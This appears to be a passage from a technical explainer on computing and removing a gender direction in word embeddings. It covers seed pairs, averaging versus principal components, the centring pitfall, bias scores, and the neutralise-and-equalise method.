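A simple model shows how much combining pairs could help. Each difference vector is scaled to length 1 and is the sum of a part shared by all pairs and a part specific to that pair. Karkada and colleagues later found roughly this pattern in their word2vec-like embeddings. The model also assumes that any two differences have the same cosine, *r*, and that the pair-specific parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. Independent random vectors in 300 dimensions nearly meet the last condition.

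Let *s* be the unit vector in the shared direction and *e*ᵢ the unit vector for the part specific to pair *i*. Each difference is then

*d*ᵢ = √*r* *s* + √(1 − *r*) *e*ᵢ.

The dot product of any two differences is √*r* × √*r* = *r*, because all the other products are zero. The cosine between a single difference and the shared direction is √*r*.

Averaging *n* differences leaves the shared part at its full length, √*r*. The pair-specific parts point in different directions, and the average of *n* unit vectors at right angles to one another has a length of only 1/√*n*. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the whole average is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. Dividing the length of the shared part by the length of the whole gives the cosine between the average and the shared direction:

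√*r* / √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) = √( *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ).

The two invented differences above follow this model with *r* = 0.5 and the shared direction (1, 0, 0). Each has a cosine of 0.71 with that direction. Their average is (0.71, 0.35, 0.35), which has a length of 0.87, so its cosine with the shared direction is 0.71/0.87, or 0.82.

For the ten real pairs, Zhang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.5 between difference vectors in Google's embedding. This is very high, since differences between randomly chosen words had an average cosine of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09. They do not specify whether their average includes the cosine of each difference with itself, which is always 1. If it does, ten of the 100 cosines are 1 and the other 90 must average (50 − 10)/90, or 0.44, but this makes little difference to the model.

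| Number of pairs | Cosine with shared direction, *r* = 0.5 | Angle | Cosine with shared direction, *r* = 0.44 | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.67 | 48° |
| 2 | 0.82 | 35° | 0.78 | 38° |
| 3 | 0.87 | 30° | 0.84 | 33° |
| 5 | 0.91 | 24° | 0.89 | 27° |
| 10 | 0.95 | 18° | 0.94 | 19° |
| 20 | 0.98 | 13° | 0.97 | 14° |

Suppose *r* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration and not measured from the ten pairs. Half of the squared length of a typical single difference is then specific to its pair. In an average of ten differences, that share falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Most of the improvement comes from the first few pairs. The length of the pair-specific part relative to the shared part is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

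Bolukbasi and colleagues combined their ten differences by taking the first principal component instead of the average. In this model the two methods give the same direction, as long as the mean difference is not subtracted first.

Ten real pairs are probably less useful than the table suggests, because they depart from the model. *She*–*he*, *her*–*his* and *herself*–*himself* are forms of the same two pronouns, so they are likely to share errors that the other seven pairs lack. In the extreme case, the pair-specific parts of these three are identical and don't cancel one another at all. The average of the ten would then have a cosine of 0.93 with the shared direction, about what the formula gives for six independent pairs. *Daughter*–*son* and *mother*–*father* may overlap in the same way, since both are about parents and children.

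Pairs also differ in quality, and a longer list makes the estimate less sensitive to an occasional bad one. Adding an eleventh pair whose difference had nothing in common with the other ten would lower the cosine only from 0.953 to 0.945. Adding the same pair to a single good one would lower it from 0.71 to 0.50.

### Errors that all the pairs share

The shared direction in the model is whatever the differences have in common, which may include more than gender. Subtracting one word of a pair from the other removes much of what the two words share. *Mother* and *father* are both family words, *girl* and *boy* both refer to young people, and *gal* and *guy* are both casual, so associations with family, youth and informality largely cancel within these pairs. In a similar example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, *grandmother* and *grandfather* are both closer to *wisdom* than *gal* and *guy*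 are, a difference unrelated to gender.

An association remains after the subtraction if it is stronger for one word of the pair than for the other. For example, if *mother* is closer to family vocabulary than *father* is, *mother* minus *father* points partly towards family. Averaging over several pairs reduces an imbalance that only one pair has, but preserves one that every pair has, however many pairs there are.

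Family is a plausible example. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia which found that articles about women mention husbands and their jobs more often than articles about men mention wives and theirs. In text like this, *she*, *her*, *woman* and *Mary* would all tend to occur near words about marriage more often than their masculine counterparts. The same would be true of age if writers mentioned women's youth more often than men's, and of formality if feminine words were more common in casual writing.

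To extend the model to show this effect, suppose that the shared direction is 0.95 times a pure gender direction plus 0.3 times a family direction at right angles to it. With *r* = 0.5, the cosine between the estimate and pure gender is 0.67 for one pair and 0.91 for ten, and it cannot exceed 0.95 however many pairs are used. A word with no gender association but a cosine of 0.4 with the family direction would score 0.12 on the shared direction, so it would look feminine. Adding pairs would make that score more stable but would not correct it.

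A researcher using the direction to study how a body of text portrays women and men would count the association between women and family as part of the result, but someone who wants only what distinguishes *aunt* from *uncle* by definition would count it as an error. Comparing the ten differences can't show whether it is one, because definitional and family associations both make them more nearly parallel.

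For the same reason, agreement between pairs is not evidence that they measure the right thing. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) reports that the bias scores of words are generally consistent across gender pairs, with most values of Cronbach's alpha at 0.7 or higher. Cronbach's alpha is a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test give consistent results. In its standardized form, it equals

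*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of questions and *r* is now the average correlation between their scores. This is the square of the cosine formula above, and it has the same limitation: alpha rises when the questions share an error, just as it does when they share a true signal. It also rises with the number of questions. With ten pairs, an average correlation of only 0.19 between their scores would be enough for an alpha of 0.7.

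Word frequency is a source of this kind of error. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* by training embeddings on a copy of Wikipedia with all its words shuffled at random. Shuffling destroys every association between words and leaves only their frequencies, so the cosines between words should have been about the same everywhere. They still depended on word frequency, and frequent words were especially similar to one another.

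This matters for seed pairs because their two words often differ in frequency. *He* is about 3.3 times as frequent as *she* in the original Wikipedia text. Valentini and colleagues deleted sentences containing *he* at random until the word occurred about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, then retrained the embeddings. For each of several thousand words, they subtracted its cosine with *he* from its cosine with *she*. Random deletion doesn't change the kinds of context in which *he* appears, so this difference should have stayed roughly the same if it were a good measure of gender.

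With GloVe, the scores changed so much that some words switched between masculine and feminine. Frequent words moved towards whichever of *she* and *he* was more frequent, and rare words moved towards the rarer one. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* looked more feminine than *hostess*, and *lioness* looked masculine. In skip-gram embeddings, mainly the frequent words shifted. At the lowest setting for *he*, *she* was about 330 times as frequent, far from the natural imbalance, so these reversals show that frequency can distort the scores but not how much it does so in ordinary text.

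Frequency would be a fully shared error if the masculine word were more frequent in every pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 gender-specific words in order of their frequency in the embedding's vocabulary. The list includes every pair except *Mary* and *John*. Of these nine pairs, the masculine word is more frequent in six (*he*, *his*, *man*, *himself*, *son* and *guy*) and the feminine word in three (*mother*, *girl* and *female*). Any error that follows the sign of the frequency gap would therefore partly cancel across the ten pairs, whereas *she* minus *he* alone would contain all of it.

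## Computing the direction: the average and the principal component

Bolukbasi and colleagues calculate the direction from defining sets, groups of words that differ mainly in the attribute of interest. For gender, each set is a seed pair. They allowed larger sets so that the method could also handle racial or religious bias, which may require them. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) points out that Bolukbasi and colleagues used only pairs in practice.

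### The 2016 algorithm

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Scale every word's vector to length 1.
2. For each defining set *D*ᵢ, compute the mean μᵢ of its word vectors. For a pair, this is the midpoint between the two words.
3. Subtract μᵢ from each word *w* in the set, and combine the results from all the sets in a matrix *C*, defined below.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition of *C* and keep its top *k* directions, which span the bias subspace. With *k* = 1, the one direction is the gender direction *g*.

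The matrix in step 3 is

*C* = Σᵢ Σ (*w* − μᵢ)(*w* − μᵢ)ᵀ / |*D*ᵢ|,

where the inner sum runs over the words in *D*ᵢ, and |*D*ᵢ| is the number of words in the set.

For any vector *v*, *v vᵀ* is a square table of the products of each pair of entries in *v*. If *v* is (1, 0.5), the rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25). Multiplying this table on both sides by a unit vector *u* gives *uᵀ*(*v vᵀ*)*u* = (*u* · *v*)², the squared projection of *v* on *u*. Since *C* is a weighted sum of these tables, *uᵀCu* is a weighted sum of squared projections on *u*. The top direction in step 4 is the *u* that makes this sum largest, so it is a first principal component.

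For pairs, the formula becomes much simpler. Let *x* be the feminine word's vector, *y* the masculine word's vector and *d* = *x* − *y* their difference. Subtracting the midpoint gives

*x* − (*x* + *y*)/2 = *d*/2 and *y* − (*x* + *y*)/2 = −*d*/2.

The minus sign disappears in the product of the vector with itself, so each word contributes ¼ *d dᵀ*. Adding the two contributions and dividing by 2, the number of words in the set, leaves ¼ *d dᵀ* for the pair. Over all pairs,

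*C* = ¼ Σᵢ *d*ᵢ *d*ᵢᵀ.

The factor of one quarter does not affect the direction, so the algorithm finds the first principal component of the uncentered difference vectors rather than their average.

For example, two word pairs might have the differences *d*₁ = (1, 0.5) and *d*₂ = (1, −0.5), where the first entry represents gender and the second something specific to each pair. Their squared projections add up to 2 on the horizontal axis and 0.5 on the vertical axis. The first principal component and the average are both (1, 0), and the component explains 2/2.5, or 80%, of the total squared length.

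### How the two estimates weight the pairs

The average and the component agree in that example, but they don't always. The component satisfies the equation

Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ · *g*) *d*ᵢ = λ*g*,

where λ is a positive number. Apart from its length, *g* is thus a weighted sum of the differences, in which the weight of each difference is its own projection on *g*. The average gives every difference the same weight.

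Because the weights and *g* depend on each other, a program can compute them iteratively. It starts with the average, uses each difference's projection on it as a weight, computes the weighted sum, and repeats with the new direction. Suppose that two differences are (1, 0) and a third is (0.6, 0.8), 53 degrees away from them. Their average is 17.1 degrees from the first two. The first round of weighting moves the estimate to 15.1 degrees, the second to 14.7, and it settles at 14.6. The principal component gives the third difference less weight than the average does, which is an advantage if the majority is right.

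Those three vectors all have length 1. If the third were twice as long, the principal component would move towards it much more than the average would.

| Third difference | Average | First principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | 17° | 15° |
| Length 2 | 27° | 39° |

Doubling a difference's length doubles its contribution to the average but quadruples its contribution to *C*. Even when the words are scaled to length 1, their differences vary in length, because less similar words have a longer difference. *Man* and *woman*, with a cosine of 0.77, have a difference with a squared length of 0.46. For a pair with a cosine of 0.5, the squared length would be 1, so that pair would count more than twice as much in *C*. The component therefore depends more on pairs whose words are less alike, which may be the pairs that differ in more than gender. Scaling each difference to length 1 removes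 this effect.

The order of the words in each pair affects the average but not the principal component, because reversing a pair changes *d* to −*d* but leaves *d dᵀ* the same. If half of the pairs had the masculine word first, the differences would largely cancel in the average. However, the component has no sign of its own, so a positive score can mean either feminine or masculine. The Python library Responsibly, which implements the 2016 method, fixes the sign by comparing the component with the difference between two chosen words, such as *she* and *he*, and reversing the component if the two point in opposite directions.

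The two estimates agree exactly if every difference has the same projection on the average and no other direction has a larger sum of squared projections. Two differences of equal length meet this condition if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Any number of unit-length differences also meet it if the cosine between every two is the same positive number, as in the model of shared and pair-specific parts above. Real lists meet the condition only approximately, and differences of unequal length or a few closely related pairs can make the two estimates differ.

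### What happens when the words change partners

The average has another property that the component lacks. If *x*ᵢ are the *n* feminine words and *y*ᵢ the *n* masculine ones, the mean difference is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *x*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ.

The right-hand side is the mean of the feminine words minus the mean of the masculine words, so it does not depend on how the words are paired. Matching *mother* with *boy* and *girl* with *father*, for example, leaves it unchanged. But scaling each difference to length 1 before averaging makes the result depend on the pairing, because the scaling factor depends on which two words form the pair.

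The principal component can change completely. In this invented example, the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents age. The word *mother* is (1, 1), *father* is (0, 1), *girl* is (1, −1) and *boy* is (0, −1).

| Pairs | Differences | Average | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mother*–*father*, *girl*–*boy* | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0), gender |
| *mother*–*boy*, *girl*–*father* | (1, 2), (1, −2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1), age |

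When words are paired with the wrong partners, the age differences have opposite signs and cancel in the average. The principal component depends on their squares, which add up to 8, compared with 2 for gender, so the estimated "gender direction" is age, with an explained share of 80%. Correct matching prevents this because subtracting one word from its partner removes what the two have in common before the differences are squared. In a longer list, mismatched pairs would usually differ in many unrelated ways, and perhaps no single difference would outweigh gender. Researchers later tested how much matching matters in real embeddings by shuffling lists of pairs.

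Because the average needs no pairs, it also works with words that have no natural partner. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) applied it to first names in a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding of Wikipedia. They took ten common male names, such as *john* and *william*, and ten common female names, such as *mary* and *victoria*. When they paired the names at random and computed principal components, the pattern of singular values resembled the one for real gender pairs. However, they considered the pairing too imprecise, since *mary* is not the opposite of *john* in the way that *she* is the opposite of *he*. They used the difference between the two groups' means instead.

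This direction had a cosine of 0.809 with the first component of their gendered word pairs, an angle of 36 degrees. That is a close match in 300 dimensions, but the two directions come from different words and different methods of combining them, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. Two independent averages of ten differences with the same shared direction and *r* = 0.5 would have a cosine of about 0.91, so the names may have a somewhat different shared direction or more noise.

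In *VERB*, a tool for visualizing these methods, Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021) call the difference between group means the 2-means method and note that the groups can have different sizes. Schmidt used this method in 2015 to compute a direction from two groups of words.

A word's score on the mean difference is also easy to interpret. If all the words have length 1, this score, a dot product, equals the word's average cosine with the feminine words minus its average cosine with the masculine words. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics* derives this equality to connect the 2016 method with the Word Embedding Association Test, a widely used measure of bias that compares average cosines. A score on the principal component makes the same comparison but gives more weight to the pairs whose differences align most closely with *g*.

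The library's "sum" method differs slightly from the mean difference. It adds up each group's vectors and scales each sum to length 1 before subtracting. The result has the same direction as the mean difference only if the two groups' means have equal lengths or point in opposite directions.

### The centring trap

Standard software for principal components first subtracts the mean of its input. If the input is a set of difference vectors, this removes the mean difference, which is the gender signal.

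For *d*₁ = (1, 0.5) and *d*₂ = (1, −0.5), the mean is (1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The first component is then (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the gender direction and explains 100% of the variance. The error isn't visible in the output, since a share of 100% looks better than the correct 80%.

user2969402, in *pca on word2vec embeddings*, a question on the programming site Stack Overflow, described a real case. The programmer was trying to reproduce the 2016 result with the same embedding and the same ten pairs. The first component should have explained more than 60% of the variance, judging by the paper's chart. Instead, the ten shares were about 28, 25, 19, 10, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2 and 0%, which looked to the programmer like the result for randomly selected vectors.

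The zero at the end suggests that the vectors were centred. Subtracting their mean makes the ten vectors add up to zero, so they can span at most nine dimensions. In the model with equal cosines, centring removes the whole shared component and leaves nine equal shares of 11%. The actual shares are much less even, with 72% in the first three. This may be partly because the differences have unequal lengths, and partly because some pairs, such as the three pairs of pronouns, share more than gender.

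One commenter said the problem was that the programmer had not scaled the differences to length 1, but another tried the code with and without this step and saw no notable change. A user found the answer in the code that Bolukbasi and colleagues had released. For each pair, that code subtracts the pair's midpoint from both word vectors and puts both results in the matrix. The user ran it with the ten pairs and recreated the paper's chart.

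The released code also uses standard software, but it avoids this problem because every *d*/2 in the matrix comes with a −*d*/2, so the mean of the rows is already zero and subtracting it changes nothing. Another user explained that the failure occurs because the original differences all point the same way, so they vary very little in the direction the programmer wanted to find.

It therefore matters which mean is subtracted. The four invented family words show three possibilities.

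| Input | Mean subtracted | What remains | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four words | Midpoint of each pair | (±0.5, 0) | Gender |
| The four words | Mean of all four words | (±0.5, ±1) | Age |
| The two differences | Mean difference | (0, 0) twice | None |

Subtracting one overall mean from all the words fails here because the words differ more in age than in gender. Rathore and colleagues describe a similar method, which takes the first principal component of a set of seed words without pairing them. This method finds the gender direction only if the chosen words vary more in gender than in anything else.

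### Text, formula and code

The Stack Overflow question arose because Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the calculation in several ways. In the section on the geometry of gender, they write that they computed the principal components of the ten difference vectors. In the chart's caption, they add that they scaled each difference to length 1. The formal algorithm and the released code subtract each pair's midpoint from its two words, and neither scales the differences.

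A comment in the source code of Responsibly says "There is a mistake in the article", quotes the sentence about difference vectors, and points to the released code. The same comment is in an earlier version of the library, named *ethically*. Scrutinizer, a service that checks code for errors, hosts a copy of that version. A second comment suggests that the formal algorithm may also contain a mistake, and that it might be equivalent to the code.

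The derivation above confirms that guess and shows that the first comment is too harsh. For pairs, the components of the uncentred differences are identical to those of the words with their midpoints subtracted, so the text and the code describe the same calculation. But the text doesn't warn readers that the differences must not be centred, so a reader who follows it with standard software will get the wrong answer.

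The discrepancy in how the differences are scaled matters because it changes the weights of the pairs. The chart isn't enough to determine which version Bolukbasi and colleagues used, because the Stack Overflow user recreated it with code that leaves the differences unequal in length.

Other authors have repeated the confusion. *Source code for fee.visualize.pca_components*, in the Fair Embedding Engine's documentation, describes a principal component analysis of differences, but the code subtracts midpoints. Rathore and colleagues understate the problem when they write that there is no "need" to centre the differences, because centring them destroys the result. *bias_direction*, a documentation page for the language-processing library AllenNLP, follows their terminology. It defines the direction as the first component of the differences and does not mention centring.

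Dev and Phillips also take the top singular vector of the uncentred differences. This gives the same direction as the 2016 method if both start from the same word vectors, because the 2016 method centres each pair on its own midpoint. Dev and Phillips nevertheless contrast the two methods, saying that the 2016 method uses principal component analysis and that centring the data allows the gender subspace to miss the origin. The methods do differ in that Dev and Phillips advise against scaling the word vectors to length 1.

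*Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (2022) lists two separate methods, taking the principal component of the differences and taking the principal component of the words after centring each pair on its midpoint. These can give different directions only if the software centres the differences, which is a mistake because it subtracts their average. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) also describes both, one for measuring bias and the other for removing it, without noting that they are equivalent for pairs.

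Descriptions from 2025 and 2026 still vary. In *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, Sugino and Itoh (2025) apply the method to Japanese. They subtract each pair's midpoint, stack the results in a matrix *M*, and take the leading direction of *MᵀM*, which matches the released code.

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, compute the differences and then "assume" that their mean is zero. By the identity for group means, this would imply that the feminine and masculine words have the same average vector, leaving no mean gender difference to find. However, their formula for the covariance matrix adds up the products *d dᵀ* and divides by the number of pairs without subtracting the mean, so as written it gives the right direction despite the assumption.

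### How dominant the first component is

Bolukbasi and colleagues report that one component explains most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than any other. To check that this was not a result of using only ten vectors, they drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, computed the share of variance each component explained, and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. For random vectors, the shares decreased much more gradually from one component to the next.

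Ten exactly perpendicular vectors would give ten equal shares of 10%. Random vectors are only nearly perpendicular, so the largest share should be about 13% and the smallest about 7%. The result for the gender pairs is far outside this range.

The model of shared and pair-specific parts predicts how large the first share should be. For *n* unit differences with the same cosine *r* between every two, the first component has a share of

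(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*,

and each of the others has a share of (1 − *r*)/*n*. With ten pairs and *r* = 0.5, the first share is 5.5/10, or 55%, and the other nine are 5% each. If *r* is 0.44, the lower value consistent with the average cosine that Zhang and colleagues report, the first share is 50%.

These figures follow partly from the mathematics, whatever the model. For any set of unit differences, the first component's share is at least the average of all *n*² cosines, including each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. Unequal cosines can raise it above this minimum. A share of more than 60% is therefore roughly what one would expect from the average cosine, given that some pairs agree more closely than others. It is another measure of how similar the differences are, not independent evidence that the method works.

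The share also depends on the number of pairs.

| Number of pairs | First share, *r* = 0 | First share, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 20 | 5% | 52.5% |
| 50 | 2% | 51% |

Adding pairs lowers the first share even though it makes the estimated direction more accurate. A high share from a short list may therefore mean less than a lower share from a long one. The Responsibly package stops with an error if the first share is below 50%, whatever the number of pairs. In the model, two perpendicular differences with nothing in common would just pass, and fifty pairs with *r* = 0.48 would fail.

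Random vectors are also a weak baseline. They share no direction, whereas the differences between words from any two classes usually share one, as the shuffled countries and capitals showed. The test establishes that the ten differences share a direction, but Bolukbasi and colleagues only hypothesize that this direction captures gender.

Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment*, used more demanding comparisons, which she and Phillips had first published in 2019. She projected all 100,000 words of the embedding onto the ten-dimensional space spanned by the differences of ten gender pairs. The first singular value was almost twice the second, and the values decreased gradually after that. Singular values are square roots of sums of squared projections, so the sum for the first direction was almost four times the sum for the second.

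Dev then repeated the procedure with three other sets of ten vectors. Random unit vectors and differences between random words produced no marked drop after the first value. Differences between a gendered word and a random word, such as *chair* and *woman*, produced one, but it was smaller than for the gender pairs. She concludes that there is roughly one important gender direction, and that the rest of the space resembles a random one.

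The half-gendered pairs complicate this conclusion. *Woman* minus *chair* does not contrast women with men, yet ten such differences also have a dominant direction, possibly because nearly all gendered words refer to people and most random words do not. Dev's test also measures how all the words in the vocabulary vary within the space, rather than how well the ten differences agree. The leading direction could therefore partly reflect a contrast that is common in the vocabulary and only loosely connected with gender. The larger drop for the real pairs supports her view that they add something, but we can't tell what that is from the size of the drop.

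### Choosing the number of directions

The number of directions, *k*, is an input to the 2016 algorithm. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 1 for gender because the first component was much larger than the rest. They give no numerical rule for choosing *k* and note that the gender subspace could have more dimensions. Most later work also uses one direction. Rathore and colleagues call it "quite rare" to use more than one for a concept. WEFE, another Python library for measuring and reducing bias, computes ten components by default but uses only the first.

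This is clearly right in the model with equal cosines, because all the components after the first have the same share and contain only pair-specific parts, so there is no reason to prefer one to another. Real lists can depart from this pattern if some pairs have a second contrast in common.

Dev and Phillips produced a case with two large components by altering the text before training. They swapped the words of 75 gender pairs in Wikipedia, changing "he was a doctor" to "she was a doctor". When they swapped every occurrence, two components became significantly larger than the others. If the swap had simply exchanged the two words of every pair, each pair's difference would have changed sign and the components would have stayed the same. But the list pairs *him* with *her* and leaves out *his*, so "her book" would become "him book", while "his book" would not change. A grammatical contrast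 of this kind could have contributed to the second component.

Kresin and colleagues report that the first component of their list explains about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten more than 93%. The list must contain more than ten pairs, since ten components would otherwise explain all the variance. The second to fifth components average about 8% each and the next five about 3%, so the variance left after the first component is spread less evenly than the model predicts. Several pairs may share other contrasts, although unequal vector lengths could have a similar effect.

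They also tested what happens when *k* increases. In GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings, removing the first component reduced the average size of neutral words' projections on the gender direction almost to zero. Removing more components changed this average little, but moved words further from their original positions and generally made their nearest neighbours less stable. These results favour *k* = 1 for removing projections on a single direction. They can't show that the other components contain no gender information, because the average measures projections on only that direction.

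Larger defining sets can require more directions because of geometry alone. Dev and Phillips give *latina*, *latino* and *latinx* as an example of a three-word set. Subtracting their mean leaves three vectors that add up to zero, which generally span a plane. If the three words were equally far from one another, two components would each account for 50% of the variance, and keeping only the first would discard half of it.

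## Measuring and removing bias along the direction, 2016 to 2026

Bolukbasi and colleagues use the ten-pair gender direction *g* for two purposes: to score how biased an embedding is, and to remove the bias.

### Direct and indirect bias

The direct-bias score starts from a set *N* of words that ought to be gender-neutral, such as occupations. It averages the size of their cosines with *g*:

DirectBias = (1/|*N*|) Σ |cos(*w*, *g*)|ᶜ.

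The exponent *c* sets how strict the score is. With *c* = 1, each word counts in proportion to its cosine with *g*, while with *c* = 0, a word counts fully if it has any component along *g*. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest *c* = 0 for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. In practice, noise gives every word some component along *g*, so *c* = 0 would give almost any embedding the maximum score of 1.

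With *c* = 1, the 327 occupations in Google's embedding score 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. A random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05, so the typical occupation leans only moderately. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show extremes such as *homemaker*. It also uses absolute values, so an embedding in which every occupation leaned towards *he* could score the same as one in which half leaned each way.

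Two gender-neutral words can also be similar to each other partly because they lean the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias and measure it by how much the cosine of the two words changes when *g* is removed from both:

β(*w*, *v*) = ( *w* · *v* − *w*⊥ · *v*⊥ / (‖*w*⊥‖ ‖*v*⊥‖) ) / ( *w* · *v* ).

Here *w*⊥ is *w* minus its projection on *g*, and ‖*w*⊥‖ is the length of *w*⊥. Suppose two words have a cosine of 0.2 and each has a component of 0.3 along *g*. These components contribute 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the dot product, so removing them leaves 0.11. Scaling the shortened vectors back to length 1 raises this to 0.12, so β is (0.2 − 0.12)/0.2, or about 40%.

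The July paper's example is the direction from *football* to *softball*. Among the occupations nearest the *softball* end were *pitcher*, *bookkeeper*, *receptionist*, *registered nurse* and *waitress*. The gender share of their similarity to *softball*, β, was 67% for *receptionist* and 35% for *waitress*, but −1% for *pitcher*, which is close to *softball* because pitchers play it. At the *football* end, β was 31% for *businessman* and 2% for *footballer*. These percentages can mislead when the original cosine is small, because a tiny change is then a large share of it. The score also counts only the gender information along *g*.

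### Neutralising and equalising

To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues first neutralise the gender-neutral words by subtracting each word's projection on *g* and scaling the result back to length 1. They then equalise selected gender pairs, so that every neutral word is equally close to both words of a pair.

An invented example with three coordinates, for gender, childcare and law, shows why the second step is needed. *Grandfather* has a large law coordinate because it is also a verb used in law.

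| Word | Original vector | After both steps |
|---|---|---|
| *babysit* | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| *grandmother* | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.64, 0.7, 0.32) |
| *grandfather* | (−0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | (−0.64, 0.7, 0.32) |

Before neutralising, *babysit* has a cosine of 0.94 with *grandmother* and 0.44 with *grandfather*. Neutralising removes the gender component of *babysit*, leaving (0, 0.96, 0), and then rescales the vector to unit length, giving (0, 1, 0). The cosines become 0.80 and 0.60. They are closer but still unequal because *grandmother* has more to do with childcare than *grandfather* does.

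Equalising averages the pair, which gives (0.06, 0.7, 0.32), and sets the gender coordinate to 0, leaving (0, 0.7, 0.32) for both words. Each word then receives a gender coordinate that brings its length to 1, here 0.64 for *grandmother* and −0.64 for *grandfather*. *Babysit* now has a cosine of 0.70 with both. Any neutralised word has equal cosines with the two words of any equalised pair, because the pair differs only along *g* and the neutralised word is perpendicular to *g*.

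The signs depend on which word of the pair lies further along *g*, not on which side of zero each word falls. *Male* and *female* both fall on the feminine side, so without centring they would have identical vectors.

Equalising can remove useful distinctions between words. *Grandfather* loses half of its association with law and *grandmother* gains one, although only *grandfather* is a legal term. The two words remain about as far apart as before, but they now differ only along the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that a program predicting text should still assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation". For such uses, they offer a softer method, a linear transformation like the one in their June paper.

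### Fewer stereotyped analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the result by running their analogy generator again and having crowdworkers judge the new top 150 pairs. The share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same, and pairs such as *ovarian cancer* and *prostate cancer* still appeared. For "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?", the answer changed from *nurse* to *physician*. The softer method reduced the stereotypes less.

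Part of the fall follows from the arithmetic. If *she* and *he* are an equalised pair, *she* minus *he* lies entirely along *g*. The difference between two neutralised words is perpendicular to *g*, so the generator scores every such pair 0, however stereotyped. Only pairs with at least one word that the method did not neutralise can appear in the list. The test confirms that the procedure worked as designed, but it cannot detect gender information outside *g*.

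The embedding performed about as well as before on standard tests. Its scores on two word-similarity tests went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and its score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0. Such small changes are unsurprising because, before rescaling, neutralising changes the dot product of two words by the product of their components along *g*. For two occupations with a typical component of 0.08, that is only about 0.006.

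Bolukbasi and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with for indirect bias, so they looked at the *softball* example again. *Infielder* and *major leaguer* joined *pitcher* at the top of the list, *bookkeeper* dropped from second to fourth, and *receptionist* and *waitress* fell out of the top five.

The method also requires a list of gender-specific words to leave unchanged. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their 218 gender-specific words and applied it to the rest of the three-million-word vocabulary, which brought the total to 6,449. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that the longer list contains *wolf cub* and *au lait* but not *godfather*. They then used this list to choose which words to neutralise in a skip-gram embedding of Wikipedia, and checked which existing analogies survived.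 Among strongly gendered analogies, 16.5% of the appropriate ones and 80.0% of the stereotyped ones survived, although the method is meant to keep appropriate analogies and remove stereotyped ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues blame the list, not the projection. Their rule compares a word's projection on the gender direction with its projection on a second direction, built from stereotyped pairs such as *doctor* and *midwife*, and neutralises the word only if the second projection is larger. This rule preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The result differs from the 2016 one partly because Bolukbasi and colleagues counted appropriate analogies among newly generated pairs, and that count can stay constant even if many of the old analogies disappear.

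### What an imprecise direction leaves behind

Neutralising removes the estimated direction exactly, but the estimate is noisy. If the estimate has a cosine of *c* with the direction that all the seed pairs share, a unit vector along the shared direction has a projection of length *c* on the estimate. Subtracting that projection removes *c*² of the vector's component along the shared direction, leaving a fraction 1 − *c*².

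In the model of shared and pair-specific parts with *r* = 0.5, removing a direction estimated from one pair leaves half of the shared component in place. Two pairs leave a third, five 17%, ten 9% and twenty 5%. By this measure, using ten pairs instead of only *she*–*he* matters much more for removing bias than for ranking the most strongly gendered words, because even a poorly estimated direction ranks those words fairly well.

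An imprecise direction can also add bias. Suppose *crew* has no component along the shared direction but has a component of −0.2 along the part specific to *woman* minus *man*, because of phrases like "man the station". Removing its projection onto that single difference gives *crew* a component of 0.1 along the shared direction, so it now leans feminine. If the direction were estimated from ten pairs, *crew* would gain only about 0.02.

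The direct-bias score would not show either problem. If the same estimate of the direction is used both to neutralise words and to measure their bias, the score afterwards is zero whether the estimate came from one pair or a hundred.

### Words that still group by gender

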